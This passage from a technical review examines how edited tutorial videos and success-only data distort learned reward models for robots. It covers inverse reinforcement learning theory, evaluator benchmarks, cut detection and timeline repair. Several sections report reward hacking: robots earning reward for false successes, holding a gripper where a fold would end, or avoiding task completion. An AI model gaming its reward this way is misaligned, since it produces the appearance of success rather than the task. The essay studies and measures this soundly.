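Skill can cause the same problem. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) considers robots that misjudge which actions a person can perform. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. A robot that has watched only perfect tosses may assume that every cook can toss a pancake. When its owner uses a spatula, it will conclude that he dislikes tossing, although he may use one because he keeps dropping the pancakes.

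Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β before learning the reward. In their experiments, people first pursued goals defined by four known reward functions, giving five pieces of feedback for each, so the researchers could see how often people chose badly. Published tutorials can't provide this measurement because their makers have already removed many of the bad choices.

A better estimate of β doesn't fix every problem, because people's mistakes aren't all random. In simulations described in *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner inferred rewards much less accurately when it assumed near-rational behaviour than when it knew about the person's irrationality. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked towards a nearby reward, so a learner that assumed good planning misjudged the value of a larger reward further away.

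### What more footage can settle

If researchers had every raw recording, including those from abandoned projects, they could count the attempts, measure how often each method works and see when people quit. They could also compare the recordings with the published videos to calculate s. This would correct the selection errors, because they are errors about what happened.

Even a complete record of people's behaviour would not fully determine what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns a person's goals into actions, including their biases. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. This is true even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

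When the woman takes down the tilted bracket, she may want a level shelf and be planning sensibly. Or she may want a tilted shelf and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Or she may be perfectly rational and have wanted to do exactly what she did, including spinning two plugs in crumbling plaster. More recordings of her can't rule out the last two explanations.

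Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the goal and the planner produces an explanation about as simple as the original. They also argue that the explanation in which she wanted everything she did is probably simpler than a realistic one, which has to describe her biases in detail. Learners therefore need beliefs about reasonable goals and behaviour that observation alone can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, a groan when a pancake hits the floor is good evidence only for an observer who already assumes that groans express displeasure.

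People make such assumptions all the time, so this result doesn't make learning from behaviour hopeless. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models specific departures from rationality, including false beliefs and inconsistent discounting of the future, and infers them together with the preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn biases more generally, but found this difficult without prior knowledge.

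Later work disagrees about how accurate the assumptions need to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But their example requires a bias constructed to affect exactly the actions in the data. Under a milder condition, they prove that

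average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/m) × D

where D measures how far the model is from real behaviour and m is a positive constant. The condition is roughly that once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. Improving the human model then lowers the limit on the reward error. Many biases they simulated met the condition, although they also found simple cases that didn't.

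*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), finds that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong account of how actions lead to results. A learner that takes its odds from the tosses published in edited videos will have this kind of wrong account.

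A rough correction for the false penalty is much better than none. If successes are 50 times as likely to be published as failures and a researcher guesses 25 times, the remaining error is log 2, or about 0.7, instead of log 50, or about 3.9. Hong's result gives some reason to expect gradual improvement in more complicated cases too, but only where its condition holds.

Researchers can learn more from controlled choices than from passive recordings if they already know part of the answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies people who must spend effort to gather information. An analyst who knows either how much these people value the results or how burdensome they find the effort can infer the other from their choices. If both are unknown, the choices alone can't determine either.

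Attitudes to risk need a similar approach. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows how to recover them by changing the rewards until a person is equally willing to take a certain result or a gamble. Researchers could offer the cook a fixed payment for turning a pancake with a spatula and a larger one for tossing it successfully, then raise the second payment until he was equally willing to do either. If they also knew his chance of success, they could work out how much the risk of dropping the pancake bothered him.

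## How reward models trained on successes judge failed attempts

In 2026, several robotics teams measured how learned evaluators score failed attempts. Most of their tests use continuous recordings of robots, so the results apply directly to survivorship bias but only by analogy to editing.

### Training with and without failures

In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that compares two camera images from a robot task and picks the one showing more progress. They used eight simulated kitchen tasks, such as moving an object from a counter to a sink. For each task, they ran a robot policy repeatedly from 30 starting arrangements, which gave them successful and failed attempts from the same starting point.

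One version of the critic learned only from successful attempts. Each training pair was two frames from the same attempt, 4 to 16 time steps apart, with the later frame labelled as more advanced. The full version also learned from pairs that matched a frame from a failed attempt with one from the same moment of a successful attempt, and the frame from the successful attempt was always labelled as better.

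The table shows how often each method picked the right frame in attempts kept out of training.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on successes and failures | 93.6% |
| Critic trained on successes only | 88.6% |
| ROVER, which prompts a model to divide a video into subtasks | 72.1% |
| ProgressLM, a model tuned to predict progress scores | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3, with no extra training | 54.7% |
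| Generative Value Learning | 53.1% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The five-point gap between the two critics looks small because most test pairs probably came from successful attempts. Sudhakar and colleagues report a 26% drop in accuracy for the critic trained only on successes when it judged pairs that compared a failure with a success. If the two critics did equally well on the remaining pairs, these pairs would make up only about a fifth of the test. A test with no failed attempts would not have shown this drop.

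The labels for these comparisons are imperfect because they rank the successful attempt higher even in the first frames, before anything has gone wrong. Both attempts start from the same arrangement, so those frames look almost identical and no critic could reliably rank them correctly.

The team also used the critics to guide a real robot arm. At each decision, the policy proposed 100 action sequences and the program kept five that differed. A video model then predicted the result of each one, and the critic chose among the predicted final images. The arm picked up a Lego brick in 11 of 50 trials without a critic, 12 with the success-only critic and 16 with the full one. When it also had to put the brick in a bowl, it succeeded in 6, 6 and 8 trials, respectively.

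These results are weak evidence that a critic needs to be trained on failures. Over both tasks, there were 24 successes in 100 trials with the full critic and 18 with the success-only critic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full critic helped more when the arm had to stack a cup on a block, raising successes from 23 to 32 out of 50, but the team didn't report results for a success-only critic on that task.

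*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect. Its models score videos of whole attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most of the source videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot demonstrations. These were all successful, so they all received a 5. The rest came from RoboArena, a set of robot evaluations with natural failures and human scores, all recorded on one type of robot.

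The team found that, before this training, a model with 4 billion parameters gave marks that differed from the correct ones by 1.032 on average. Training it only on successful demonstrations, which always earned full marks, raised the average error to 1.450. When the training data also included failure examples derived from those demonstrations, the error was 0.845.

A likely explanation is that the model learned to recognise a video's source. If only RoboArena's robot fails in training, a model can do well by giving every other robot a score of 5. On RoboArena's videos, the two trained versions had similar errors, 0.797 without the added failures and 0.806 with them. Natural failures on one robot were therefore not enough to teach the model about failure on others. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the benchmark's other failures were produced by the same procedure as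 the added training examples, which gave the model trained on them an advantage.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias toward predicting success in a model that generates video instead of scoring it. Given an image and a series of robot actions, the model predicts what the cameras will see next. The team used it to replay 50 short interactions with known outcomes. After tuning on expert demonstrations, the model predicted success in 11 of the 20 real failures. After the team added recordings of the robot's own attempts to the training data, that number fell to 1, while the number of real successes wrongly predicted as failures rose from 2 to 4 out of 30.

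The added recordings included successes as well as failures, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The result still matters for reward models because some systems use them to judge a video model's predictions. Sudhakar and colleagues found that their video model sometimes showed the arm holding a Lego brick that the real arm had failed to grasp. Even with a perfect reward model, a system would choose the wrong action if it relied on a false prediction like this.

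### Full marks for a closed drawer

Many evaluators are general-purpose models with little or no training on robot rewards. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including two of their own, on 2,831 robot recordings. A person had checked the correct score for each recording. The table shows the average error of six of the models.

| Model | All recordings | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
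| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If all five marks were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models did worse. The GPT and Gemini models in the table also made larger errors on RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally, than on the benchmark as a whole.

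An average error doesn't show whether a model is too generous or too strict, since giving a 5 to an attempt that deserves a 3 counts the same as the reverse. The commercial models are also from 2025. Newer ones may do better, although the more recent evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested still missed most drops in progress.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is designed for robots and for estimating progress, but Lee and colleagues describe three attempts that it scored incorrectly. In one, the robot had to pull out a drawer. The gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 out of 5 to another attempt in which the drawer opened. In the third, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave full marks although the toy was still hanging above the towel.

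When the team prompted the model to describe these videos, it named the objects correctly but got the decisive moments wrong. It described the gripper's fingers closing around the handle and pulling in the closed-drawer video, and the monkey being placed on the towel in another. The model may have filled in the usual ending for those two videos, but that can't explain why it missed the success in the open-drawer video, where its description stopped when the gripper was about to take hold. The team chose these examples to illustrate errors, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

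Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, to judge whether a robot's attempts had succeeded, and compared its yes-or-no answers with human labels on a small sample of 40 attempts.

| Human label | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Success (22 attempts) | 15 | 7 |
| Failure (18 attempts) | 8 | 10 |

The model accepted 8 of the 18 failed attempts (44%), but with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. These errors mattered because the team wanted to train a robot on the attempts the model accepted. It accepted 23 in total, so about a third of the robot's examples of good work would have shown failures.

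The team reduced these false positives by accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. A stricter limit can't recover the seven successes the model had already rejected, and it may reject others. Losing some successes was acceptable because the team was selecting from 500 computer-generated attempts per task.

### When a robot trains on the score

A scoring error that affects one attempt in a hundred could become common during reinforcement learning if it raises the robot's reward and the robot learns to cause it reliably.

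Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on the drawer and monkey tasks, using a different source of reward each time. They tested each policy in 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

With Gemini's scores, the robot gained one extra success in 20 trials on the monkey task. In at least some attempts, it probably received full reward for holding the toy over the towel, so letting go would have earned it nothing more. The comparison with the human judge is inexact because the person marked only success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The order of the results still agrees with the team's simulations, in which reward models with smaller errors led to better robot policies (correlation 0.83).

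*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which robots began with random actions and had no demonstrations, human marks or success signal. Their only reward was a model's running estimate of progress. The paper compares several models on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. One of the models is the team's own, also called SOLE-R1, which writes out its reasoning about recent frames before estimating progress.

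For each task, perceived success, the highest progress score the model gave during an attempt, was compared with true success, the highest real reward. Because perceived success is a peak, a single frame scored far too high can raise it a lot. When a robot fails with high perceived success, it has earned reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When perceived success is also low, the model has scored the failure correctly, but its rewards haven't guided the robot well enough for it to improve.

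GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1 more often failed by giving too little guidance. SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and recorded the main error in each failure.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
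| Saw a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the available view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on cues that usually accompany success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These percentages, including GPT-5's 42% for false successes, are shares of each model's failures, not of all attempts. With so few attempts per model, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 9% and 35% or more is large. A robot can exploit a false success much more easily than a missed one, because a missed success gives it no reward.

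### Ordering shuffled frames

Generative Value Learning (GVL) uses a general-purpose vision-language model to estimate how complete a task is in each frame of a video. The model receives a description of the task but no training on it. It also receives the frames in random order, so that it can't estimate progress by counting them.

Researchers usually score progress estimates with Value-Order Correlation, the rank correlation between the estimates and the frames' original order. It is 1 if later frames always get higher estimates, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. On expert demonstrations with good recordings, a high score is a reasonable sign that a model recognises progress. Schroeder and colleagues used it to compare SOLE-R1 with GVL on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, and SOLE-R1 scored higher on real expert demonstrations.

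The same score is hard to interpret for a failed attempt. Suppose a robot lifts a cup halfway to a shelf and then lowers it back to the table at the same speed. A perfect reward model's estimates would rise and fall symmetrically, giving a correlation of 0, but a model that produced random estimates could also score 0.

The toy monkey shows the opposite problem. The robot makes steady progress until the toy is above the towel, so a perfect judge's estimates would rise to perhaps 80% and the correlation would be 1. Only the final estimate shows that the task is unfinished, and a rank correlation doesn't measure its size. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that an attempt succeeded, though a low one is a reason to check it. Lee and colleagues note that the OpenGVL leaderboard, which ranks models by this measure, uses only successful demonstrations.

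Sudhakar and colleagues did include failures in their comparison. They gave GVL a demonstration with progress labels as an example, then checked which of two frames it gave the higher estimate. Its accuracy averaged 53.1% across the eight tasks, little better than guessing, and ranged from 46.2% to 58.4%. The average combines pairs from successful attempts with pairs that include a failure, so it doesn't isolate GVL's behaviour on failed attempts. The paired frames were also close together in time, which makes them harder to rank than frames from across a whole video.

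### Missing failures, weak perception and editing

An evaluator can give full marks to a robot that failed to open a drawer because it was trained on few failures, or because it can't detect whether the drawer moved. Schroeder and colleagues tested both explanations by retraining SOLE-R1 without parts of its data. When they removed the genuine unsuccessful and clumsy attempts but kept successful videos with some sections played backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. Backward playback shows a robot undoing its progress, but it can't show many of the ways a grasp goes wrong.

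Another version kept the failed attempts but removed general training on spatial relations and on changes between images, and reward hacking increased again. Reward hacking can therefore come from a lack of failed attempts in the training data or from weak perception, and a high score for a failed attempt doesn't show which is responsible.

Other results suggest that perception is also a problem. In tests by Sudhakar and colleagues, ROVER and ProgressLM averaged 73% accuracy when the two frames were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% when the gap was roughly one to five seconds. A gripper a millimetre out of place can look almost correct and still ruin the grasp, and failure examples won't help a model that can't detect the difference.

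Errors on successful attempts also help separate the explanations. A model biased towards success should accept too many failures but reject few successes. The yes-or-no judge used by Guo and colleagues rejected 32% of successes and accepted 44% of failures, so it seems to have had trouble detecting either outcome. The sample is too small to show whether it was also biased towards success.

Training a reward model on failures doesn't guarantee a useful reward. RoboReward learned from many failed attempts, but in tests by Schroeder and colleagues, robots trained with it almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks. The tests were particularly hard for RoboReward because it scores whole attempts, and a robot acting at random rarely earns more than the minimum score.

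None of these comparisons isolates the effect of editing. In the closest test, Lee and colleagues took successful recordings that they had cut short to create artificial failures, and removed them from the training data. The average error rose from 0.845 to 1.075. But they had given each shortened video a lower score because it showed an unfinished task, whereas tutorial makers usually cut the middle of a job and keep the successful end.

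A direct experiment would start with uncut recordings of many attempts at the same tasks, including failures. Researchers could make one version with the waiting removed, another with the setbacks removed and a third with only the best takes. They would train separate copies of the same model on equal amounts of footage from each version, then test them all on the same uncut attempts. Cutting the waiting should mainly distort the model's estimates of time, while removing setbacks and failed takes should mainly affect how it scores failures.

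The robot studies probably underestimate how badly reward models trained on online tutorials judge failed attempts, though no one has tested this directly. A recording of a successful robot attempt can still include a missed grasp followed by a second try. Video editors often cut such moments from tutorials, so a model trained on them has even fewer examples of failure.

### The case for edited footage

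One could argue that edited video suits reward models because they mainly need to identify the goal. Tutorials often show the finished result in close-up, under good light, while the narrator explains what to look for. A clear picture of a toy on a towel might prevent more mistakes than an hour of robot footage shot from a distance. RoboCLIP's reward worked reasonably well in simulation, even though its underlying network was trained on tutorials from HowTo100M.

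The critic in Sudhakar and colleagues reached 88.6% accuracy when trained only on successful examples, while a larger version of the same base model without this training scored 49.9%. Adding failures to the training data raised accuracy by another five points. Successful footage may be nearly enough to train a model to rank the stages of an attempt that is going well.

A stronger argument is that the failures don't have to come from people. Robots fail in their own ways, and a video of a person tearing a pancake may be little help in recognising a badly aligned gripper. If so, it would be useful for reward models to learn success from human videos and failure from the robot's own attempts.

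*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind called Dynamics-Guided Action Correction. It first trains three models on human videos: a policy that proposes actions, a dynamics model that predicts their results, and a value model that estimates how promising each result is. It then adapts the dynamics and value models on the robot's own attempts, because human videos contain too few examples of the failures that robots experience.

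When the robot fails, the method finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to guide new proposals. The dynamics model predicts the result of each proposal, and the one with the highest value becomes a training example for the policy, so nobody has to demonstrate the correction. Across seven real tasks on two robots, the average success rate was 81%, compared with 40% for a policy that only imitated the same demonstrations.

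The 41-point improvement comes from the whole procedure, including the robot's extra practice and the way the procedure builds corrections. On five of the tasks, Chen and colleagues used the same models and data to train a policy on imagined attempts instead, and success averaged 70.7% rather than 85.3%. The result shows that value models from human video can be part of a successful system, but it doesn't show that success-only video is enough to judge failures.

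Heavy editing would also interfere with this method. A frame at time t in a video that ends at time T has the training value

V = γ^(T − t) × r

where γ is the discount factor, and r is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. In a video that ends in success, a cut would therefore raise the value of every earlier frame, as it would with VIP. And if every video ends in success, the model never sees a negative value during this stage of training.

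The dynamics model and the value model also use the three-dimensional movement of points over a few frames. At a jump cut, those points would appear to leap. A tutorial would therefore be useful mainly between cuts, and even there the values would be wrong unless someone restored the time removed by the cuts.

Relying on the robot for failures works best when those failures do little harm. A robot can miss a Lego brick a hundred times without damaging anything, but drilling into a water pipe even once would do damage. Failures from safer tasks might help make up for the ones that are too dangerous to collect. The full critic in Sudhakar and colleagues was right 74% of the time on six simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, well above guessing but far below its 93.6% on familiar tasks.

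## Repairing the timeline of edited footage

Researchers can repair part of an edited video's timeline without collecting any failed attempts. They can look for cuts and speed changes, then estimate the missing time, or they can tie progress labels to stages of the task. They can also choose a reward that depends less on elapsed time.

### Finding the cuts

A shot-boundary detector finds the points in a video where one continuous recording ends and another begins. *TransNet V2* (Souček and Lokoč, 2020) describes a widely used detector that shrinks each frame to 48 by 27 pixels and processes 100 frames at a time, with filters that cover time as well as height and width. It also compares each frame's colours and learned visual features with those of the 50 frames before it and the 50 after it. The detector then gives each frame a probability of being a transition, and any frame above 0.5 counts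 as a cut.

The usual measure of a cut detector's accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of detected cuts that are real with the share of real cuts that are detected. TransNet V2 scored 96.2% on BBC nature documentaries but only 77.9% on ClipShots, a large collection of online videos. Errors in the ClipShots labels may explain part of the difference.

Jump cuts are harder to detect than changes of scene. When a tutorial switches from the sink to the maker's face, nearly every pixel changes. At a jump cut within one camera angle, the background stays the same and perhaps only a hand and a spanner move. In a frame 48 pixels wide, the spanner may cover only a handful of pixels. A quick hand movement can change the picture as much as a jump cut does, so a more sensitive detector would also report more false cuts.

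TransNet V2 probably also had few jump cuts to learn from. Souček and Lokoč made 85% of its training transitions by joining randomly chosen pieces of video, and two such pieces would rarely show the same scene from the same angle. *AutoShot* (2023) includes an example, from short online videos, of a slight transition that TransNet V2 missed and a newer detector found.

People don't always agree on what counts as a boundary either. *Multi-Modal Music Information Retrieval* (2020) describes a music video that joins several takes of a singer in front of a fixed camera. He changes position abruptly about three times a second, but the sequence looks like one scene because the camera doesn't move.

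Newer detectors mostly solve problems other than finding jump cuts. *PERSIST* (Lin, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that favours a frame as a boundary only if the picture changes and stays changed. This helps it ignore a flash or a shaken camera, after which the picture returns to what it was. On ClipShots, it made about a quarter fewer false detections than TransNet V2 while still finding the real transitions. But a jump cut can fail the same test, because the picture looks much the same afterwards. *MSBench* (2026) combines two other recent detectors and correctly identified 58 of 59 hard cuts, but these were in AI-generated videos whose scripts call for changes of shot.

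Makers can also disguise a jump cut by zooming in or out at the cut, or by covering it with a shot of somebody else reacting. *PodReels* (2023) describes both methods as part of its software for editing podcast videos. In a tutorial, a close-up of a tool could cover the cut in the same way. A detector might find the cuts into and out of the close-up but not show that the main recording had skipped ten minutes in between. Adobe's MorphCut smooths away the jump itself, but in the comparison in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (2019) it failed when the speaker's head moved, so it is less of a concern for footage of moving hands.

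### What splitting at every cut loses

Researchers usually split a video at its cuts, which stops a model from learning across them but also loses the connection between the clips. If the five-minute tap video had 20 cuts, it would yield 21 clips averaging 14 seconds each. A method that treats the last frame of each clip as a goal would learn 21 goals, most of them half-finished repairs.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset*, point out that a "shot boundary is not necessarily an event boundary". Someone may keep pouring into the same jar, or finish a sentence, after a cut. They therefore find cuts with TransNet V2 but keep neighbouring shots together. Their clips average 8.55 seconds and 5.35 shots, so splitting at every cut would have left pieces averaging about 1.6 seconds. They wanted multi-shot clips for training video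 generators, and cuts are probably less frequent in ordinary tutorials.

Another option is to keep the pieces together and treat the gap as unknown. If the video runs in order, at normal speed or faster, the real time between two frames on either side of a cut is at least the time on screen. This makes it a censored observation, like the failure tolerance of a cook who succeeds. A network that predicts a temporal distance d could keep the usual penalty, (d − δ)², for frames that are δ steps apart in a single shot. For frames on either side of a cut, it could use

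max(0, δ − d)²

which penalises a prediction only when it is shorter than the visible gap. The network would no longer learn that the two frames are close together. It would still need some other evidence of how far apart they are.

### Estimating the missing time

A sped-up shot keeps frames from the whole action, so a program can estimate its speed from the way things move. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, built two models for this. The first detects whether the speed changes near the middle of a two-second clip. Speeding up a recording raises its pitch, so the team searched for sudden shifts in pitch and collected over 8,000 training examples without labelling them by hand. The model learned from these examples to detect speed changes from the picture alone. It was right for 92.4% of test clips, compared with 59.5% for Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model.

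Relying on the sound would often fail with tutorials, because many makers add music or play normal-speed narration over sped-up footage. A model that uses only the picture avoids this problem.

The second model estimates the speed itself. If V is a clip and Vᵏ is the same clip played k times faster, the estimate f should also be k times larger. Training therefore minimises

[log f(Vᵏ) − log(k·f(V))]²

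This works even when nobody knows the clip's true speed, but it teaches the model only ratios. Doubling every estimate would leave the penalty unchanged, so Wu and colleagues added a small set of videos with known speeds. They tested the model on 111 videos whose titles or descriptions stated the speed. Its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 1.6 for a human expert.

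If the man sped up the 40 minutes of fitting 40-fold, an error of that size would give an estimate of 21 or 76 minutes. With the other two stages at their true lengths, fitting would take up 51% or 79% of the job. The true share is 67% and the edited video shows 20%, so even a poor estimate is a large improvement. The error on tutorials could be bigger, though, because the team worked mainly on slow motion.

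It is harder to tell from footage how long a wait lasted than how long an action took. *SpeedNet* (2020) describes an earlier detector that rated a gymnast's short pause as about equally likely to be normal or sped up, whichever version of the video it received. A shot of oil soaking into a rusted nut would look nearly the same at any speed. General-purpose models do poorly even when things move. In *The Pulse of Motion* (2026), every model tested failed badly at judging a video's true frame rate, and one answered 30 frames per second every time. Progress evaluators built on such models probably can't correct for altered speed by themselves.

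A jump cut leaves no frames from which to estimate a speed, so the length of the gap has to come from somewhere else. DemoCut's "2 minutes later" titles give it directly. A spoken remark or a clock on the wall could also help. A program could read the captions, search the transcript, and estimate the real length of each stage as

Σ s·ℓ + Σ g

where ℓ is the on-screen length of a segment, s is its estimated speed and g is the stated gap at a cut.

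Suppose the tap video has the caption "3 minutes later" during preparation and "10 minutes later" during finishing, and the program estimates that the fitting footage is sped up 30 times instead of 40. The estimated lengths of the three stages are then 4.5, 30 and 12.5 minutes, a total of 47. The moment the tap is in place gets a progress label of 0.73, close to the true 0.75.

Time cues vary in reliability. DemoCut calculates its captions from the footage it skips, but a maker who types a caption by hand may round the number or make a joke. A remark that sealant needs an hour to dry gives the recommended wait, which the maker may have ignored. Makers may also be more willing to caption a wait than a mistake, in which case the repaired timeline would undercount the time they spent on setbacks.

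### Labels tied to stages of the task

Researchers can also base progress labels on stages of the task instead of elapsed time. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *SARM* for robots that fold T-shirts. Some crumpled shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so labels based on position in the recording could give the same flattened shirt a score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

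The method takes in recordings in which annotators have marked the first and last frame of every stage. Each stage k receives a weight αₖ, which is its average share of the running time across all the recordings. A frame t in stage k gets the label

y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖ·(t − sₖ)/(eₖ − sₖ)

where sₖ and eₖ are the stage's first and last frames in that recording. For the first stage, only the last term applies. The label reaches the same value at the end of a stage whether the stage took 20 seconds or two minutes, but between those points it still rises with the clock.

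SARM trains two networks on these labels. One predicts the current stage from recent camera images and the robot's joint positions, and the other estimates progress within that stage.

Chen and colleagues compared SARM with ReWiND, a model that uses position labels, on 36 attempts by a real robot, divided equally among successes, partial successes and failures. SARM put 35 attempts in the right group and ReWiND put 27. On a shorter job, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM scored 30 and ReWiND 28. SARM's separate network for recognising stages may account for some of its advantage.

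The team also used the two models to train robot policies on 200 hours of demonstrations, giving more weight to moments that the model scored as making more progress. The table shows how many of 12 trials each policy completed.

| Training data | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equally weighted | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
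| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Keeping only the fast demonstrations is like a video maker choosing the quickest take. This filtering helped the robot with a flat shirt but not with a crumpled one, which it first had to flatten, a slow and irregular process.

The labels for the one-hour tap job depend on where the weights come from. Suppose a second maker's edited video is 20% preparation, 40% fitting and 40% finishing. The table compares the labels that different methods would give to the same two moments.

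| Source of the label | Preparation finished | Tap in place |
|---|---|---|
| Real elapsed time | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Position in the first edited video | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Timeline repaired with captions and estimated speed | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Stage weights averaged over both edited videos | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Equal weight for each stage | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Stage weights from uncut recordings of similar jobs | 0.08 | 0.75 |

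Position labels would give the fitted tap 0.50 in one edited video and 0.60 in the other. Averaging makes the two videos agree, but both makers shortened the fitting, so the average shortens it too.

A few uncut recordings could be enough to estimate the weights, because the method needs only three numbers. If fitting's share of the job typically varies by about 10 percentage points between repairs, ten uncut recordings would give its average share to within about 3 points. Researchers could then apply the weights to any number of edited videos, provided someone marked the stages in each.

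Some tutorials skip a stage. Chen and colleagues discard recordings that lack the full sequence, which would rule out many edited videos. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* gives initial credit for any stage that a job doesn't need. For example, a parcel whose label already faces up starts with credit for the flipping stage. The same rule would suit a tutorial that opens with the old tap already removed.

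Stage labels can't correct the timing inside a stage. Suppose the video shows only the first and last 30 seconds of the fitting, with a jump cut between them. With weights from uncut recordings, the frames on either side of the cut both get a label of about 0.42, but real progress is 0.09 before the cut and 0.74 after it. The plain position label would be 0.40, so the anchors barely help there. The error can't exceed the weight of the stage, so dividing the fitting into shorter stages would reduce it.

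A model that recognises the stages of a task isn't necessarily trained on labels anchored to them. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recognises 21 general actions, such as pouring or pulling, to avoid annotating each new task. But it learns to predict −(T − t)/T, the remaining share of the recording as a negative number, which is the position label minus 1. Removing the action recogniser raised its average squared error on ten tasks from 0.020 to 0.034. Recognising the stage therefore improved its predictions, but editing would still distort the labels.

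### Rewards from predicted motion

Verghese and Atkeson, in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, avoid measuring the distance to the goal. They object that temporal distance lets one irregular moment affect many labels. If a person pauses to answer the door, for example, every earlier frame gets a lower value, whereas a cut would raise those values. They also argue that a model trained mostly on successes may reward a robot for making the right motions without doing the task.

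Their own model predicts where points on the relevant objects will be in the next frame. Its inputs are the current and previous images, the positions of those points, and the fraction of the video that has elapsed, t/T. The training clips come from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, and other programs find the objects and track the points. The team subtracts the movement of the background because the wearer's head moves the camera.

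When the robot attempts the task, each step earns a reward based on

Σ max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between a point's predicted and actual movement, and the sum covers the tracked points on the objects. A point that moves in the predicted direction earns the full amount, and one that moves sideways or backwards earns nothing. At first the robot avoided finishing tasks, because finishing ended the attempt and its supply of reward. The team fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward, which had ranged from 0 to 1.

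In the real-world tests, the robot started with a policy trained on ten demonstrations per task and then practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs, with 20 trials after each run.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP's reward | After practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
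| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, the robot learned to skip the first corner and hold its gripper where a successful fold would end. In a microwave attempt, it missed the handle but pulled back anyway. VIP still gave some reward, while the motion reward gave none because the microwave hadn't moved.

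The comparison gives the motion reward a slight advantage, because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task, whereas VIP is a general model that works from a picture of the goal. In simulation, the two rewards worked about equally well for opening a cabinet.

Neither model learned from edited tutorials, but the motion reward should work better with some edits. A jump cut corrupts only the predictions that span it, and researchers can delete the affected frames if a detector finds the cut. Removing a wait does little harm, since the team already drops frames in which no point moves more than half a pixel. A moderate speed-up mainly changes how far a point moves between frames, and the reward depends only on direction. But at 40 times normal speed, neighbouring frames in a 30-frame-per-second video would be more than a second apart in real time, and a hand turning a spanner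 could have reversed direction.

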